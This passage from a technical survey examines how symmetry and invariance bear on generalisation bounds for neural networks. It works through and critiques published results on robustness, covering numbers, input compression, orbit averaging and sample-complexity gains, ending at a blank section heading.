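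Equivariance allows a smaller table. The output at one token depends on that token's value, which has 8 options, and on the multiset of the other three tokens, which has C(10, 3) = 120. The table therefore needs 8 × 120 = 960 rows, each holding only the 8 numbers for one token, which makes it 8.5 times smaller overall.

### The Deep Sets experiment

Sannai and colleagues also tested whether the generalisation gap falls as the symmetry grows. The task was to predict the sum of 48 numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution. They grouped the numbers into T vectors of equal length, with T = 2, 4, 6 or 8, and trained a Deep Sets network invariant under permutations of these vectors. Each network had three equivariant layers, one invariant layer and one fully connected layer. They trained it for 500 epochs on 60 examples and tested it on 10,000. The reported gaps are means over five runs.

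They compare the measured gaps with the curve 1/√(T! n^(2/T)) on a logarithmic scale. The curve falls from 0.091 at T = 2 to 0.003 at T = 8. They report that the measurements lie below the curve and have the same slope, which they take as support for the theorem.

The curve's position is not evidence, because it depends on setting C = 1 and omitting the sampling term, which alone is about 0.3 for 60 examples and δ = 0.05. The data also violate the theorem's assumptions, since normally distributed numbers are not confined to a cube and the sum is unbounded.

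The covering argument does not predict the slope of the plotted curve. All four groupings have 48 input dimensions, so the corrected expression is (T! n)^(−1/48). This falls by only about 19 per cent between T = 2 and T = 8, whereas the curve falls about 30-fold.

If the gap really fell that fast, something else must have caused most of the decline, possibly the smaller number of weights. An equivariant layer acting on T vectors has two different blocks of weights instead of T², just as the Deep Sets matrix has two free weights instead of T². At fixed layer widths, going from T = 2 to T = 8 therefore reduces the layer's free weights 16-fold. With only 60 training examples, this could matter a great deal, and the experiment does not separate it from the effect of having fewer distinguishable inputs.

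## Counting inputs that a network treats alike

A network can treat inputs alike because of an exact symmetry, because the inputs lie close together and its output changes slowly, or because it learned during training to ignore their differences. The effective input cardinality is the number of groups of inputs that the network treats alike, and a family of bounds on the generalisation gap depends on this number instead of on the weights. K now stands for the number of groups, or cells, and c for a Lipschitz constant.

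### From cells to a bound

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divide the set of possible examples (inputs together with their labels) into K cells before seeing any data. They call a learning algorithm (K, ε)-robust if the trained model's loss at any point differs by at most ε from its loss at any training example in the same cell. For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model h satisfies

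|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ ε + √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

The proof starts by splitting the expected loss into the mean losses in the K cells, weighted by the cells' probabilities. Replacing each probability with the share of training examples in that cell changes the weighted sum by at most the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities and shares. Replacing the mean loss in each cell with the losses of the training examples there changes it by at most ε. The sum of absolute differences is twice the largest error in estimating the probability of any union of cells. There are 2ᴷ such unions, and Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound gives the square root.

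The quantity 2ᴷ is also the number of ways to give each cell one of two labels. When ε = 0, the robustness bound is exactly twice the finite-class bound for a class of that size. But the robustness bound does not involve a hypothesis class, so it can be small however many functions the network can represent, as long as the trained network's loss hardly varies within each cell.

Majority voting is a simple example of a robust algorithm. It gives every input in a cell the most common label among the training examples in that cell. The prediction is constant within each cell, so splitting each cell by label gives 2K cells with ε = 0.

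For other models, the cells come from covering the examples with balls, as in the earlier argument. If the trained model's loss, as a function of the example, has Lipschitz constant c, and N balls of radius γ/2 cover the set of examples, then the algorithm is robust with K = N and ε = cγ. A smaller γ lowers ε but raises K.

Suppose D numbers between 0 and 1 describe each example, c = 1, and the distance between two examples is their largest difference in any coordinate. The cells are then cubes of side γ, and K = γ⁻ᴰ. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound in two dimensions is smallest with 81 cells, where it equals 0.22. In ten dimensions it is smallest with two intervals per axis, or 1,024 cells, where it equals 0.88. As n grows, the smallest bound shrinks like n^(−1/(D+2)).

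For a feed-forward network with L layers, Xu and Mannor obtain ε = (αβ)ᴸγ, where α limits the sum of the absolute weights entering any unit and β is the steepest slope of the activation function. This does not depend explicitly on the width, but the depth is the exponent. With αβ = 2 and ten layers, the cells must be 1,024 times narrower than for a network with c = 1, which multiplies K by 1,024ᴰ.

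The best cell size often depends on the trained model. A weighted union bound lets us choose K after training, from a list of partitions fixed in advance. Giving each K the share δ/(K(K+1)) of the failure probability replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(K(K+1)/δ), which loosens the bound only slightly. The theorem also holds under some dependence between examples. If they come from a Markov chain whose state soon becomes nearly independent of its starting point, the square-root term shrinks like n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2).

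This robustness condition is strict. If the loss is either 0 or 1, ε equals 1 whenever the decision boundary crosses the cell of even one training example. Xu and Mannor therefore allow the condition to fail for some training examples and add the share of these examples to the bound. They also prove that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is "weakly robust". Weak robustness only requires the average loss on most new samples to be close to the training loss, so we learn little about cells from this result. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that a model that generalises well need not come from an algorithm that is robust in the original sense.

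### Counting only the occupied cells

The MNIST images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so cells of side 0.1 number 10⁷⁸⁴, and a bound containing √K is useless. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, point out that no proof can improve on √K for every distribution. They instead use the number K_S of cells that contain at least one training example. For losses of at most 1, their bound is

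R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + ε + (√2 + 1) √(K_S ln(2K/δ) / n) + 2K_S ln(2K/δ) / n.

Estimating the empty cells' probabilities one by one reintroduces √K. But their total probability is 1 minus that of the occupied cells, so a lower bound on the occupied cells' total probability is enough. If the cells' probabilities fall exponentially when sorted from largest to smallest, K_S grows only like a power of ln n.

Kawaguchi and colleagues compared K with K_S on seven image datasets and found that K_S was far smaller. K_S can never exceed n, so this is not a demanding test. For MNIST, with n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2K/δ) is about 1,809, and the terms after ε add up to less than 1 only if the images fall into at most three cells. They must occupy far more than three, because two images share a cell only if all 784 pixels agree to within a tenth.

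Kawaguchi and colleagues also projected the images onto three random directions and divided the projected space into cells. This gave K = 100, with fewer than 30 cells occupied and n about 60,000. For a loss of 0 or 1, their bound is looser than the original bound of Xu and Mannor at these values, although they describe it as significantly tighter here too. With 29 occupied cells, the terms after ε come to 0.16 in the new bound and 0.05 in the original. The new bound is smaller only if at most two cells are occupied. Such coarse cells probably also mix images of different digits, which can push ε up to 1 in both bounds.

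### Invariant classifiers and the factor √|G|

Invariance reduces K directly. *Generalization Error of Invariant Classifiers* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) considers a base set X₀ of inputs and a finite set G of transformations that leave the correct label unchanged. G need not be a group. The full input set X contains every transformed version of every member of X₀.

Suppose that the classifier's outputs have Lipschitz constant 1 and that every training input is at least γ away from the decision boundary. A cell of diameter γ that contains a training input then lies on one side of the boundary, so ε = 0. With C classes, this takes K = C·N(X, γ/2) cells, where N(X, γ/2) is the number of balls of radius γ/2 needed to cover X. (The published theorem uses a confidence score in place of the distance γ. The score can be twice the distance to the boundary, so its cover should strictly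 use balls half as large.)

An invariant classifier allows larger cells, each combining a piece of X₀ with all its transformed copies. K then falls to C·N(X₀, γ/2). Sokolić and colleagues prove that the main term of the bound shrinks by a factor of at least √|G| under two conditions:

- No transformation in G brings two members of X₀ closer together.
- The copies of X₀ under different transformations lie more than γ apart.

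Under the separation condition, no ball of radius γ/2 can intersect two copies. Covering X therefore requires separate balls for each copy, so it takes at least |G| times as many balls as covering X₀.

The separation condition rules out any connected input set, including the cube of all inputs to a set network, so the theorem does not justify a factor of √(T!) for permutations. When the theorem applies, the square root is correct because the margin γ fixes the size of the cells, whereas the bound of Sannai and colleagues leaves that size unspecified.

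Sokolić and colleagues give an example with 16 × 16 images of a cross, a circle, a corner and a curve. Each image has 256 cyclic shifts, and they checked numerically that the separation condition holds for balls of radius below 0.375. The main term is then 16 times smaller for a shift-invariant classifier. If each of the 1,024 shifted images occupies its own cell, K falls from 4,096 to 16. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the whole bound falls from 2.46 to 0.23, which is less than a 16-fold reduction because the sampling term does not change. Quarter turns of the cross and the circle give no reduction because they leave both shapes unchanged.

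To test the square root on real images, they rotated MNIST digits by random multiples of 180, 90 or 45 degrees, so that |G| was 2, 4 or 8. They compared an ordinary convolutional network with an invariant one, which processes every rotated copy of an image and averages the results. The invariant network's generalisation gap was about the same for all three sets of rotations, while the ordinary network's gap increased with |G|. The ratio of the ordinary network's gap to the invariant network's roughly followed √|G|.

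The agreement with the theory depended on the amount of data. With few training images, the ordinary network did worse than predicted, and with many it did better, perhaps because it had learnt part of the invariance from the examples. As a control, Sokolić and colleagues replaced each image with the average of its rotated copies. This made the images invariant to rotation, and the two networks then performed equally well.

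An experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, compared a baseline network trained without transformed images with one trained on randomly shifted and flipped images. The second network's training also penalised differences between an image's representation and that of its transformed version. Its generalisation gap was between 1.5 and 2 times smaller than the baseline's. Combining shifts of up to four pixels in each direction with flips gives 162 transformations, so the factor in the theory would be √162, or about 12.7. The theory does not apply directly, because the baseline was already partly invariant to shifts and the other network was only approximately invariant.

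### How far transformations shrink a dataset

Zhu, An and Huang (2021), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*, count the training examples that remain after removing those that the others can nearly reproduce through transformations. Their method does not require the transformations to form a group, so it also allows cropping, which is not reversible, and could in principle allow replacing words with synonyms.

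In this analysis, the distance between two images is the length of the shortest path between them, where movement within the orbit of any training image is free. An ε-sample cover is a subset of the training images such that every training image lies within ε of a member. The sample covering number N is the size of the smallest such subset.

For ε = 0, an invariant model's outputs on the N inputs in the cover determine its outputs on all n training inputs. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, the Rademacher complexity of the class is at most 24√(N/n). With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this is below 1 only if N is at most 86. No image in CIFAR-10 is an exact rotation of another, so for rotations N equals 50,000 and the bound is 24, which is uninformative because the complexity of a class with such outputs is never more than 1.

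Exact reproduction is not required if the function has a Lipschitz constant. An invariant function with Lipschitz constant c changes by at most cε between an image and its representative, because its output does not change along the free parts of the path. The analysis can then use the representatives alone, adding a term of 4cε√(1 − N/n) to the Rademacher complexity.

To estimate N, Zhu and colleagues first compute, for every pair of images, the smallest distance between any transformed version of one and any transformed version of the other. A shortest-path algorithm then reduces these distances wherever a route through the orbits of other images is shorter. Finally, a clustering algorithm searches for a small set of representatives. It may miss the smallest set, so the estimate can be too large but not too small. Continuous transformations must be sampled, for example with one rotation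 per degree or 50 random crops per image, and any error from sampling also makes the estimate too large.

They compared the estimates with the performance of networks trained to be invariant. On ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional objects, changing the viewpoint gave a much smaller cover than flipping, rotating or cropping. On the other datasets, cropping gave the smallest cover. Transformations with smaller covers generally led to smaller generalisation gaps. The table shows the results for CIFAR-100, with covers of a sample of 1,000 images.

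| Transformation | Cover size, ε = 5.7 | Cover size, ε = 7.5 | Cover size, ε = 9.4 | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 990 | 950 | 60.1% | 39.9 points |
| Flipping | 1,000 | 984 | 945 | 66.5% | 33.5 points |
| Rotation | 1,000 | 976 | 921 | 67.8% | 32.2 points |
| Cropping | 995 | 965 | 863 | 72.4% | 27.5 points |

At the two coarser resolutions, the cover sizes rank the transformations in the same order as the gaps, but they do not predict how much each transformation reduces the gap. At ε = 9.4, cropping reduces the cover size by 9 per cent and its square root by 5 per cent, while the gap falls by 31 per cent.

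The bound is also uninformative at this resolution. For cropping, the term 4cε√(1 − N/n) is about 13.9c, so it stays under 0.1 only if the network's Lipschitz constant c is below about 0.007. The sample covering number therefore seems useful for choosing between transformations before training, but it does not guarantee the resulting accuracy.

### Graph networks and node order

A graph network takes a set of nodes, the edges between them and often a feature vector for each node. When it makes one prediction for the whole graph, the numbering of the nodes doesn't affect the result. There are about 3.5 × 10¹³ graphs on ten numbered nodes, but only 12,005,168 if graphs that differ only in their numbering are counted as one. With two possible labels, K is twice the number of graphs. For ε = 0, the main term of the robustness bound then drops below 1 at about 33 million examples, compared with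 about 10¹⁴ without the invariance.

Most graph networks use message passing, in which each node repeatedly updates its vector using its neighbours' vectors. These networks treat even more graphs alike. For example, if all nodes have the same features, message passing cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles. In both graphs, every node has two neighbours with the same vector as its own, and this stays true after every update.

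Covering graphs of different sizes requires a distance between them. *A Graphon-Signal Analysis of Graph Neural Networks* (Levie, 2023) uses a version of the cut distance, which compares the density of edges between groups of nodes and ignores how the nodes are numbered. The paper extends this distance to node features and shows that the set of all graphs with bounded features has a finite cover at every radius. Sufficiently regular message-passing networks are Lipschitz in this distance, so a robustness bound can be derived from the finite cover and the Lipschitz constant.

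The cover is finite but enormous. By the weak regularity lemma, any graph can be approximated to within ε by dividing its nodes into groups and recording only the edge densities within and between the groups. This may require as many as 2^(a/ε²) groups, for some constant a. Even with a = 1 and ε = 0.5, there are 16 groups and 136 densities. Allowing only two values for each density gives 2¹³⁶, or about 10⁴¹, combinations.

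*Covered Forest* (Vasileiou, Finkelshtein and colleagues, 2025) refines this approach by using graph distances suited to message passing. Its analysis accounts for the structure of the graphs, the way nodes combine their neighbours' vectors, and the loss function. These finer distances matter because the cut distance barely distinguishes sparse graphs from one another. If each of 10,000 nodes has ten neighbours, the edge density is only 0.001, so the graph is very close in cut distance to one with no edges.

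### Counting cells with mutual information

A cover counts every region of the input space equally, even regions where data never fall. The input compression bound is meant to count only the cells that matter for the actual distribution. *Bounding generalization error with input compression* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2022) reports that Tishby presented the bound in lectures in 2017, and that Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby wrote it up in 2019.

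The bound uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(X) is roughly the average number of bits needed to describe an input X. The mutual information I(X;Z) is how many fewer bits are needed, on average, given the network's representation Z of the input, so I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z).

The argument assumes that nearly all probability falls on about 2^H(X) "typical" inputs of roughly equal probability. Each value of Z is compatible with about 2^H(X|Z) of them. The representation therefore distinguishes about

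2^H(X) / 2^H(X|Z) = 2^I(X;Z)

cells. Two classes allow 2^(2^I(X;Z)) labellings of these cells, and putting this number into the finite-class bound gives

R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √((2^I(X;Z) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

(A factor of ln 2 in front of 2^I(X;Z) is missing, which makes the formula slightly larger than necessary.)

Galloway and colleagues trained one of their models on 1,000 satellite images from the EuroSAT dataset, and its estimated mutual information was at most 7.75 bits. This corresponds to about 215 cells and 2²¹⁵ (about 5 × 10⁶⁴) labellings. With δ = 0.05, the bound is √((215 + 3) / 2,000) ≈ 0.33. The measured gap was slightly negative, because accuracy was 97.9 per cent on training images and 98.7 per cent on new ones. Each additional bit doubles the number of cells, so at 10 bits the bound would be about 0.72.

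### Tests on infinitely wide networks

Galloway and colleagues tested the bound on infinitely wide, fully connected networks. The output of such a network for a given input has a Gaussian distribution over random initial weights, with a known mean and covariance, even after training by gradient descent. This let them calculate upper and lower limits on I(X;Z) from the training examples.

They made nine two-class problems from each of five image datasets. For each dataset, they trained 900 models on 250 to 2,000 examples, varying the depth, activation function and strength of regularisation, and checked each model at five points during training. Since δ was 0.05, the bound should have held in at least about 95 per cent of cases. The table shows how often it did, and the figures for one of the most accurate models on each dataset.

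| Dataset | Share of cases in which the bound held | Gap of an accurate model | Its bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 0.0 points | 11.2 points |
| FashionMNIST | 100% | −0.1 points | 7.2 points |
| SVHN | 44.5% | 24.6 points | 28.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.3% | 5.6 points | 7.6 points |
| EuroSAT | 93.6% | −0.9 points | 25.6 points |

The values for the accurate models are far smaller than those of most other bounds for neural networks. But the failure rates on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 are much too high for a valid 95 per cent guarantee. A second experiment, which used all 45 pairs of classes and continued training to its limit, gave similar results, with success rates of 27 per cent on SVHN and 68 per cent on CIFAR-10. The formula did better among models with high test accuracy, but selecting those models requires test data, which a bound should make unnecessary.

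The values stay below 1 partly by design. The lower limit on I(X;Z) can never exceed log₂ n bits, so Galloway and colleagues discard cases in which the upper limit exceeds log₂ n. In the remaining cases 2^I(X;Z) is at most n, so the bound cannot be much above √(1/2) ≈ 0.71. Their stricter threshold of 0.5, the error rate of random guessing between two classes, is a more meaningful test.

Training on random labels gave mixed results. With weak regularisation, a network fitted both the true and the random labels of the EuroSAT images perfectly. The bound, calculated from the lower limit on I(X;Z), was correctly higher for random labels (54.1 points) than for true ones (40.5 points). With stronger regularisation, the gap on random labels was 21.3 points, but the bound was only 15.5 points even when calculated from the upper limit.

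Galloway and colleagues caution that the bound need not hold in this test, because the training labels were random and the test labels were not. This difference does not explain the failure, because the gap would have been the same if the test labels had been random too. Any classifier is right half the time on average on new examples with random labels, and the network was also right half the time on the true test labels.

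### Why the typical-set argument fails

Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, identify two errors in the argument for the input compression bound. One concerns typical sets of inputs, which rely on a theorem about sequences of symbols as their length goes to infinity. In that limit, the entropy of the whole sequence and 2^H(X) also go to infinity. For inputs of a fixed size, a few may be common and a great many rare, and entropy does not count the rare ones properly.

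This can break the bound. Suppose, for example, that one input occurs with probability 0.9 and 40,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The entropy is 2.0 bits, which suggests four typical inputs. If the representation keeps everything, I(X;Z) is also 2.0 bits, and the bound for 1,000 examples is √((4 + 3) / 2,000) ≈ 0.06. The training data contain only about 100 of the rare inputs. A classifier that is right on every training input and wrong on all others therefore has a training loss of 0 and an expected loss of almost 0.1.

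If the representation is fixed before training, Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove that a correct version of the bound exists. With H the entropy of the representation, a gap of at most ε requires no more than

n = (2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

examples. The new element is the ε in the exponent. With H = 7.75 bits and ε = 0.1, this is more than 2⁴⁶⁵ examples, compared with about 11,000 according to the typical-set formula. The constant 6 may be larger than necessary, but Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues also construct distributions that require about 2^((H−1)/ε) examples, so the exponential dependence on 1/ε is real. Assuming that inputs consist of many separate parts, as images consist of patches, hardly changes the result.

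The more serious problem for neural networks is that training also determines the representation. A network could memorise the training labels, then map each training input to its label and every other input to 0. This one-bit representation has at most two cells, so the input compression bound is about 0.05 for 1,000 examples. But if the labels are random and the inputs never repeat, the training loss is 0 and the expected loss is 1/2. Xu and Mannor avoid this problem by requiring the partition to be independent of the training data. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues conclude that a low-entropy representation does not guarantee generalisation if the network learnt it from the same examples.

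### Mutual information in deterministic networks

The mutual information I(X;Z) is a poor measure of what an ordinary trained network ignores, because the network has no randomness. If different inputs always produce different representations, even slightly different ones, then Z determines X, and by this measure the network has discarded nothing. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Goldfeld and colleagues that, in deterministic networks with strictly increasing or decreasing activation functions, the mutual information is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones. It therefore cannot be used to detect compression during training.

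Rounding the representation into bins can give finite, changing values. But Saxe and colleagues argued in 2018 that the compression reported in earlier experiments might be due to the binning and to activation functions that flatten out at both ends. They found no such general loss of information in networks with the more common ReLU activation.

Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, notes that mutual information can be calculated exactly only for a limited number of well-defined distributions. Infinitely wide networks avoid the problem because Z varies with the random initial weights, even for a fixed input. Galloway and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to finite-width networks. The infinite-width approximation becomes less accurate with more training examples, stronger regularisation or greater depth.

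Adding noise to the representation also makes the mutual information finite, but the number of cells then depends on the amount of noise. Suppose Z is a single number spread evenly between 0 and 1, plus noise spread evenly over an interval of width 0.01. The mutual information is about 6.6 bits, or about 100 cells. Halving the noise width doubles the number of cells, although the underlying network and its predictions have not changed.

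## How much data symmetry saves

The counting arguments so far give upper bounds on the generalisation gap. A smaller upper bound for invariant networks does not prove that they generalise better, because ordinary training might find a nearly invariant function anyway. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, raise this objection to the work of Sokolić and colleagues and of Sannai and Imaizumi. They instead calculate how much the expected loss itself falls.

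### Splitting a predictor into its average and the rest

The orbit average of a function f under a finite group G is

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ over g in G of f(g·x).

The orbit average f̄ is always invariant under G, and the remainder r = f − f̄ averages to zero over every orbit. For example, if G swaps two numbers, f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ splits into f̄(x) = 2x₁ + 2x₂ and r(x) = x₁ − x₂.

Suppose the input distribution is invariant, so that x and g·x are equally likely for every g. Then E[s(x)r(x)] = 0 for every invariant function s, because replacing x with g·x does not change this expectation or the value of s, and averaging r(g·x) over all g gives zero.

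Now let the labels be f*(x) plus independent noise with mean zero, where f* is invariant, and let the loss be the squared error. Since f* − f̄ is invariant, its product with r averages to zero, and

R(f) − R(f̄) = E[(f* − f̄ − r)²] − E[(f* − f̄)²] = E[r(x)²].

Averaging thus lowers the expected loss by the mean square of the remainder, however training arrived at f. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the reduction in the example is 2 for every symmetric target. It is zero only if f is already invariant. (Elesedy and Zaidi call this difference a generalisation gap, but it compares the expected losses of two models.)

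The result also supports the common practice of averaging a trained network's predictions over transformed copies of each input. A few copies are usually enough, because with k random transformations the mean square of the remainder falls on average to 1/k of its original value. For an input of ten elements, ten random orderings therefore give 90 per cent of the reduction that averaging over all 3.6 million orderings would give.

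Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, consider a harder version, in which one fixed set of transformations must work for every function in a class. Under mild conditions, the number of transformations needed is proportional to |G| for exact symmetry and to log|G| for approximate symmetry. Using fewer transformations reduces computation but not the number of training examples needed. For the group of all permutations of 100 elements, ln|G| is about 364.

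### Linear regression

For linear regression, Elesedy and Zaidi calculate the expected size of the remainder. Let an input consist of D independent normal numbers with variance 1, and let the noise have variance σ². The group acts by rotations or reflections, which include permutations. With n > D + 1 examples, the expected excess risk of least squares over the true function is σ²D/(n − D − 1), and every direction in weight space contributes equally. Averaging removes the contributions of all directions whose orbit average is zero. If there are A such directions, the expected loss falls by

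σ²A/(n − D − 1).

The table applies this to D = 10, n = 100 and σ² = 1.

| Group | Size | A | Excess risk before averaging | Excess risk after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection of one coordinate | 2 | 1 | 0.112 | 0.101 |
| Cyclic shifts | 10 | 9 | 0.112 | 0.011 |
| All permutations | 3,628,800 | 9 | 0.112 | 0.011 |

Invariance to all permutations saves no more data than invariance to the ten cyclic shifts, because in both cases the only invariant linear functions are multiples of the sum. The size of the group therefore has no direct effect here, and the excess risk falls by a factor of T rather than T!, the number of permutations.

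Imposing the symmetry before fitting reduces the excess risk further. A least-squares fit that uses only the sum has an excess risk of σ²/(n − 2). With 100 examples, this is close to the excess risk from averaging afterwards. With 12 examples, the excess risk is 10 for ordinary least squares, 1 after averaging and 0.1 for the constrained fit.

When there are fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest one. Averaging then helps even without noise, because the shortest vector generally isn't invariant. With 50 noiseless examples in 100 dimensions and a permutation-invariant target of variance 1, averaging reduces the excess risk from 0.5 to about 0.25.

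For equivariant targets, A is the number of linearly independent linear maps minus the number of linearly independent equivariant ones. A linear map from T numbers to T numbers has T² free weights, and permutation equivariance leaves only two, those of the Deep Sets matrix. Averaging therefore removes A = T² − 2 directions.

### When the group multiplies the number of examples

Functions that are not linear can benefit from more of the group. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, study kernel ridge regression, which minimises the squared error on the training data plus a penalty on how strongly the function varies. Some very wide neural networks behave in a similar way. The inputs lie on a compact manifold, a closed smooth surface such as a sphere, and the target has s square-integrable derivatives. If the kernel is invariant,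 the expected excess risk is at most proportional to

(σ²V/n)^(s/(s + D/2)),

where V is the volume of the quotient space and D is now its dimension. A matching lower bound shows that no other method can improve on this by more than a constant in the worst case.

For a finite group, V is the volume of the original space divided by |G|, so the symmetry has the same effect as having |G| times as much data. Permutations of T elements therefore effectively multiply n by T!. This agrees with the corrected covering calculation, where |G| and n also appear only as a product. The proof fully covers permutations, including points with equal elements, where copies of the sorted region touch.

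The extra data lowers the excess risk more when the target is smoother. For ten one-dimensional elements and a target with ten derivatives, the exponent is 2/3, and the excess risk falls by a factor of about 24,000. With only one derivative, the exponent is 1/6 and the factor is 12. The root-mean-square error then falls by a factor of 3.5, close to the limiting gain of 4.5 from the covering argument for Lipschitz functions.

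The proof counts independent waves on the manifold up to a given frequency. On a circle, each positive frequency k has two waves, sin(kθ) and cos(kθ). The reflection that sends θ to π − θ preserves the sine if k is odd and the cosine if k is even, so the two-element group it generates preserves exactly half the waves. For a general finite group G, the share of waves preserved tends to 1/|G| as the frequency increases.

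Continuous groups, such as rotations, have infinitely many members and can lower the dimension D. A function on a sphere that is unchanged by rotation about a fixed axis depends only on latitude relative to that axis, so D falls from 2 to 1. With s = 2, the exponent rises from 2/3 to 4/5. At n = 10,000, n^(-2/3) is about 0.0022 and n^(-4/5) is about 0.0006.

For clouds of T points in space, Tahmasebi and Jegelka count a reduction from 3T dimensions to 3T − 6, from three directions of shifting and three of rotation, in addition to the factor T!. For 100 points, 294 dimensions remain out of 300, so the rate hardly improves. (The example is also only approximate, because it places the points in a cube with opposite faces joined, and most rotations do not preserve that space.)

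A similar argument works in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) merges equivalent situations and actions, which divides its bound on the number of poor trials by the product of the orbit sizes.

### Why the full factor can take too much data

The factor |G| applies in the limit of very large n. In *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) show how the gain builds up for vectors of T numbers that lie on a sphere. They split functions into spherical harmonics, which are polynomials grouped by degree, and calculate the share that is invariant at each degree. The gain at each degree is the inverse of this share. For permutations of ten numbers, the counts are as follows.

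| Degree | Independent functions | Invariant functions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 54 | 1 | 54 |
| 5 | 1,782 | 4 | 446 |
| 10 | 68,068 | 20 | 3,403 |
| 20 | 5,328,180 | 190 | 28,043 |

The first row is the linear case, with its factor of T. Even at degree 20, the ratio is less than 1 per cent of 10!, which is about 3.6 million. An invariant model already has 953 independent functions to fit up to degree 20, so a few thousand examples cannot determine much of the target function above that degree. At such sample sizes the gain is large but probably far below 10!.

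How fast the ratio approaches |G| depends on how much of the input each permutation moves. Swapping two elements leaves all the others in place, so its effect on the share of invariant functions shrinks only like one over the degree. A cyclic shift moves every element, so its effect shrinks much faster when T is large. The ratio therefore gets close to T at a low degree for cyclic shifts, but it takes a very high degree to get close to T! for the group of all permutations.

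Bietti and colleagues also prove that a smaller gain appears at lower degrees. For 40 elements, the share of invariant functions is at most 2/21!, about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, plus an error that shrinks like 1/k¹⁰, where k is the degree. The full gain is a factor of 40!, about 8 × 10⁴⁷, but the error in that bound shrinks only like 1/k.

Their simulations with 12 coordinates fit this account. Shifting coordinates within six blocks of two gives a group of 64 transformations, and shifting within two blocks of six gives 36. The improvement from the larger group appeared only with more data, because many of its transformations move only a few coordinates.

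Invariance also leaves the exponent of n unchanged for finite groups. If the target is only Lipschitz, the excess risk on a D-dimensional sphere still shrinks like n^(−2/(D+2)), which is extremely slow when D is large.

### Which functions of a sequence need few examples

A language model's output depends on word order, so these results do not apply to it directly. *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers* (Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel, 2024) uses a weaker symmetry that holds for the distribution of networks before training, but not necessarily for each network. If the positional encodings are random and independent, a randomly initialised transformer is as likely to compute a given function as the same function with the positions reordered. The analysis covers one transformer block that predicts the next token, and the symmetry applies to the T tokens before the last one.

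When the block is infinitely wide, training with a suitable amount of noise is equivalent to Bayesian inference with a Gaussian process. The kernel of this process is the average of f(X)f(Y) over random initial weights. Its eigenfunctions are patterns that the network learns at different rates. From n examples, it learns approximately the share

λ/(λ + σ²/n)

of a pattern with eigenvalue λ, where σ² is the noise variance. Learning half of the pattern takes n = σ²/λ examples.

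If the data distribution is also permutation-symmetric, reordering the tokens turns one eigenfunction into another with the same eigenvalue. The eigenfunctions therefore come in families, which correspond to irreducible representations of the symmetric group (the smallest sets of functions that reorderings mix only with each other). The eigenvalues sum to about 1, so each eigenvalue in a family of m functions is at most about 1/m. Learning any function in the family takes at least on the order of σ²m examples.

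Let xⱼ be 1 if token j is a particular word and 0 otherwise. For polynomials in these indicators over T tokens, the relevant families have C(T, k) − C(T, k−1) members for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. With 100 tokens, the first four sizes are 1, 99, 4,850 and 156,750. The word's total count belongs to the family with one member, and the difference between x₃ and the average of all the xⱼ belongs to the family with 99. Products of two indicators have a part in the family with 4,850. The network can therefore learn word counts from few examples, but functions that depend on k particular positions need at least about Tᵏ examples.

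This seems to conflict with the experiments of Edelman and colleagues, in which a transformer learned a function of three particular positions from a number of examples that grew like log T. The difference is probably that their network could learn where to attend. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel is fixed before training, and Lavie and colleagues leave feature learning to future work.

One test of these predictions used sequences from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which tokens in odd positions had one distribution and tokens in even positions another. The target depended only on totals over the odd and even positions. With softmax attention, the eigenvalues for totals did not shrink as the sequence length T grew, and those in the next family shrank like 1/T, the slowest decline that the family sizes allow. The number of examples needed to learn this target should therefore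 not grow with T, whereas a fully connected network would need a number proportional to T.

The simplest statistics of natural text may be close to permutation-symmetric, although the text itself is not. Lavie and colleagues split the variation of words across positions in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into waves of different frequencies. Under permutation symmetry, word correlations would be the same at all non-zero frequencies. The correlation matrices at the non-zero frequencies they sampled were very similar, with almost identical eigenvalues, and differed from the matrix at frequency zero.

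This evidence concerns only first-order correlations, so it is relevant to functions that are linear in the context, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. The symmetry of text has not been tested for second-order functions, such as finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what came after it.

### Measuring sample size against group size

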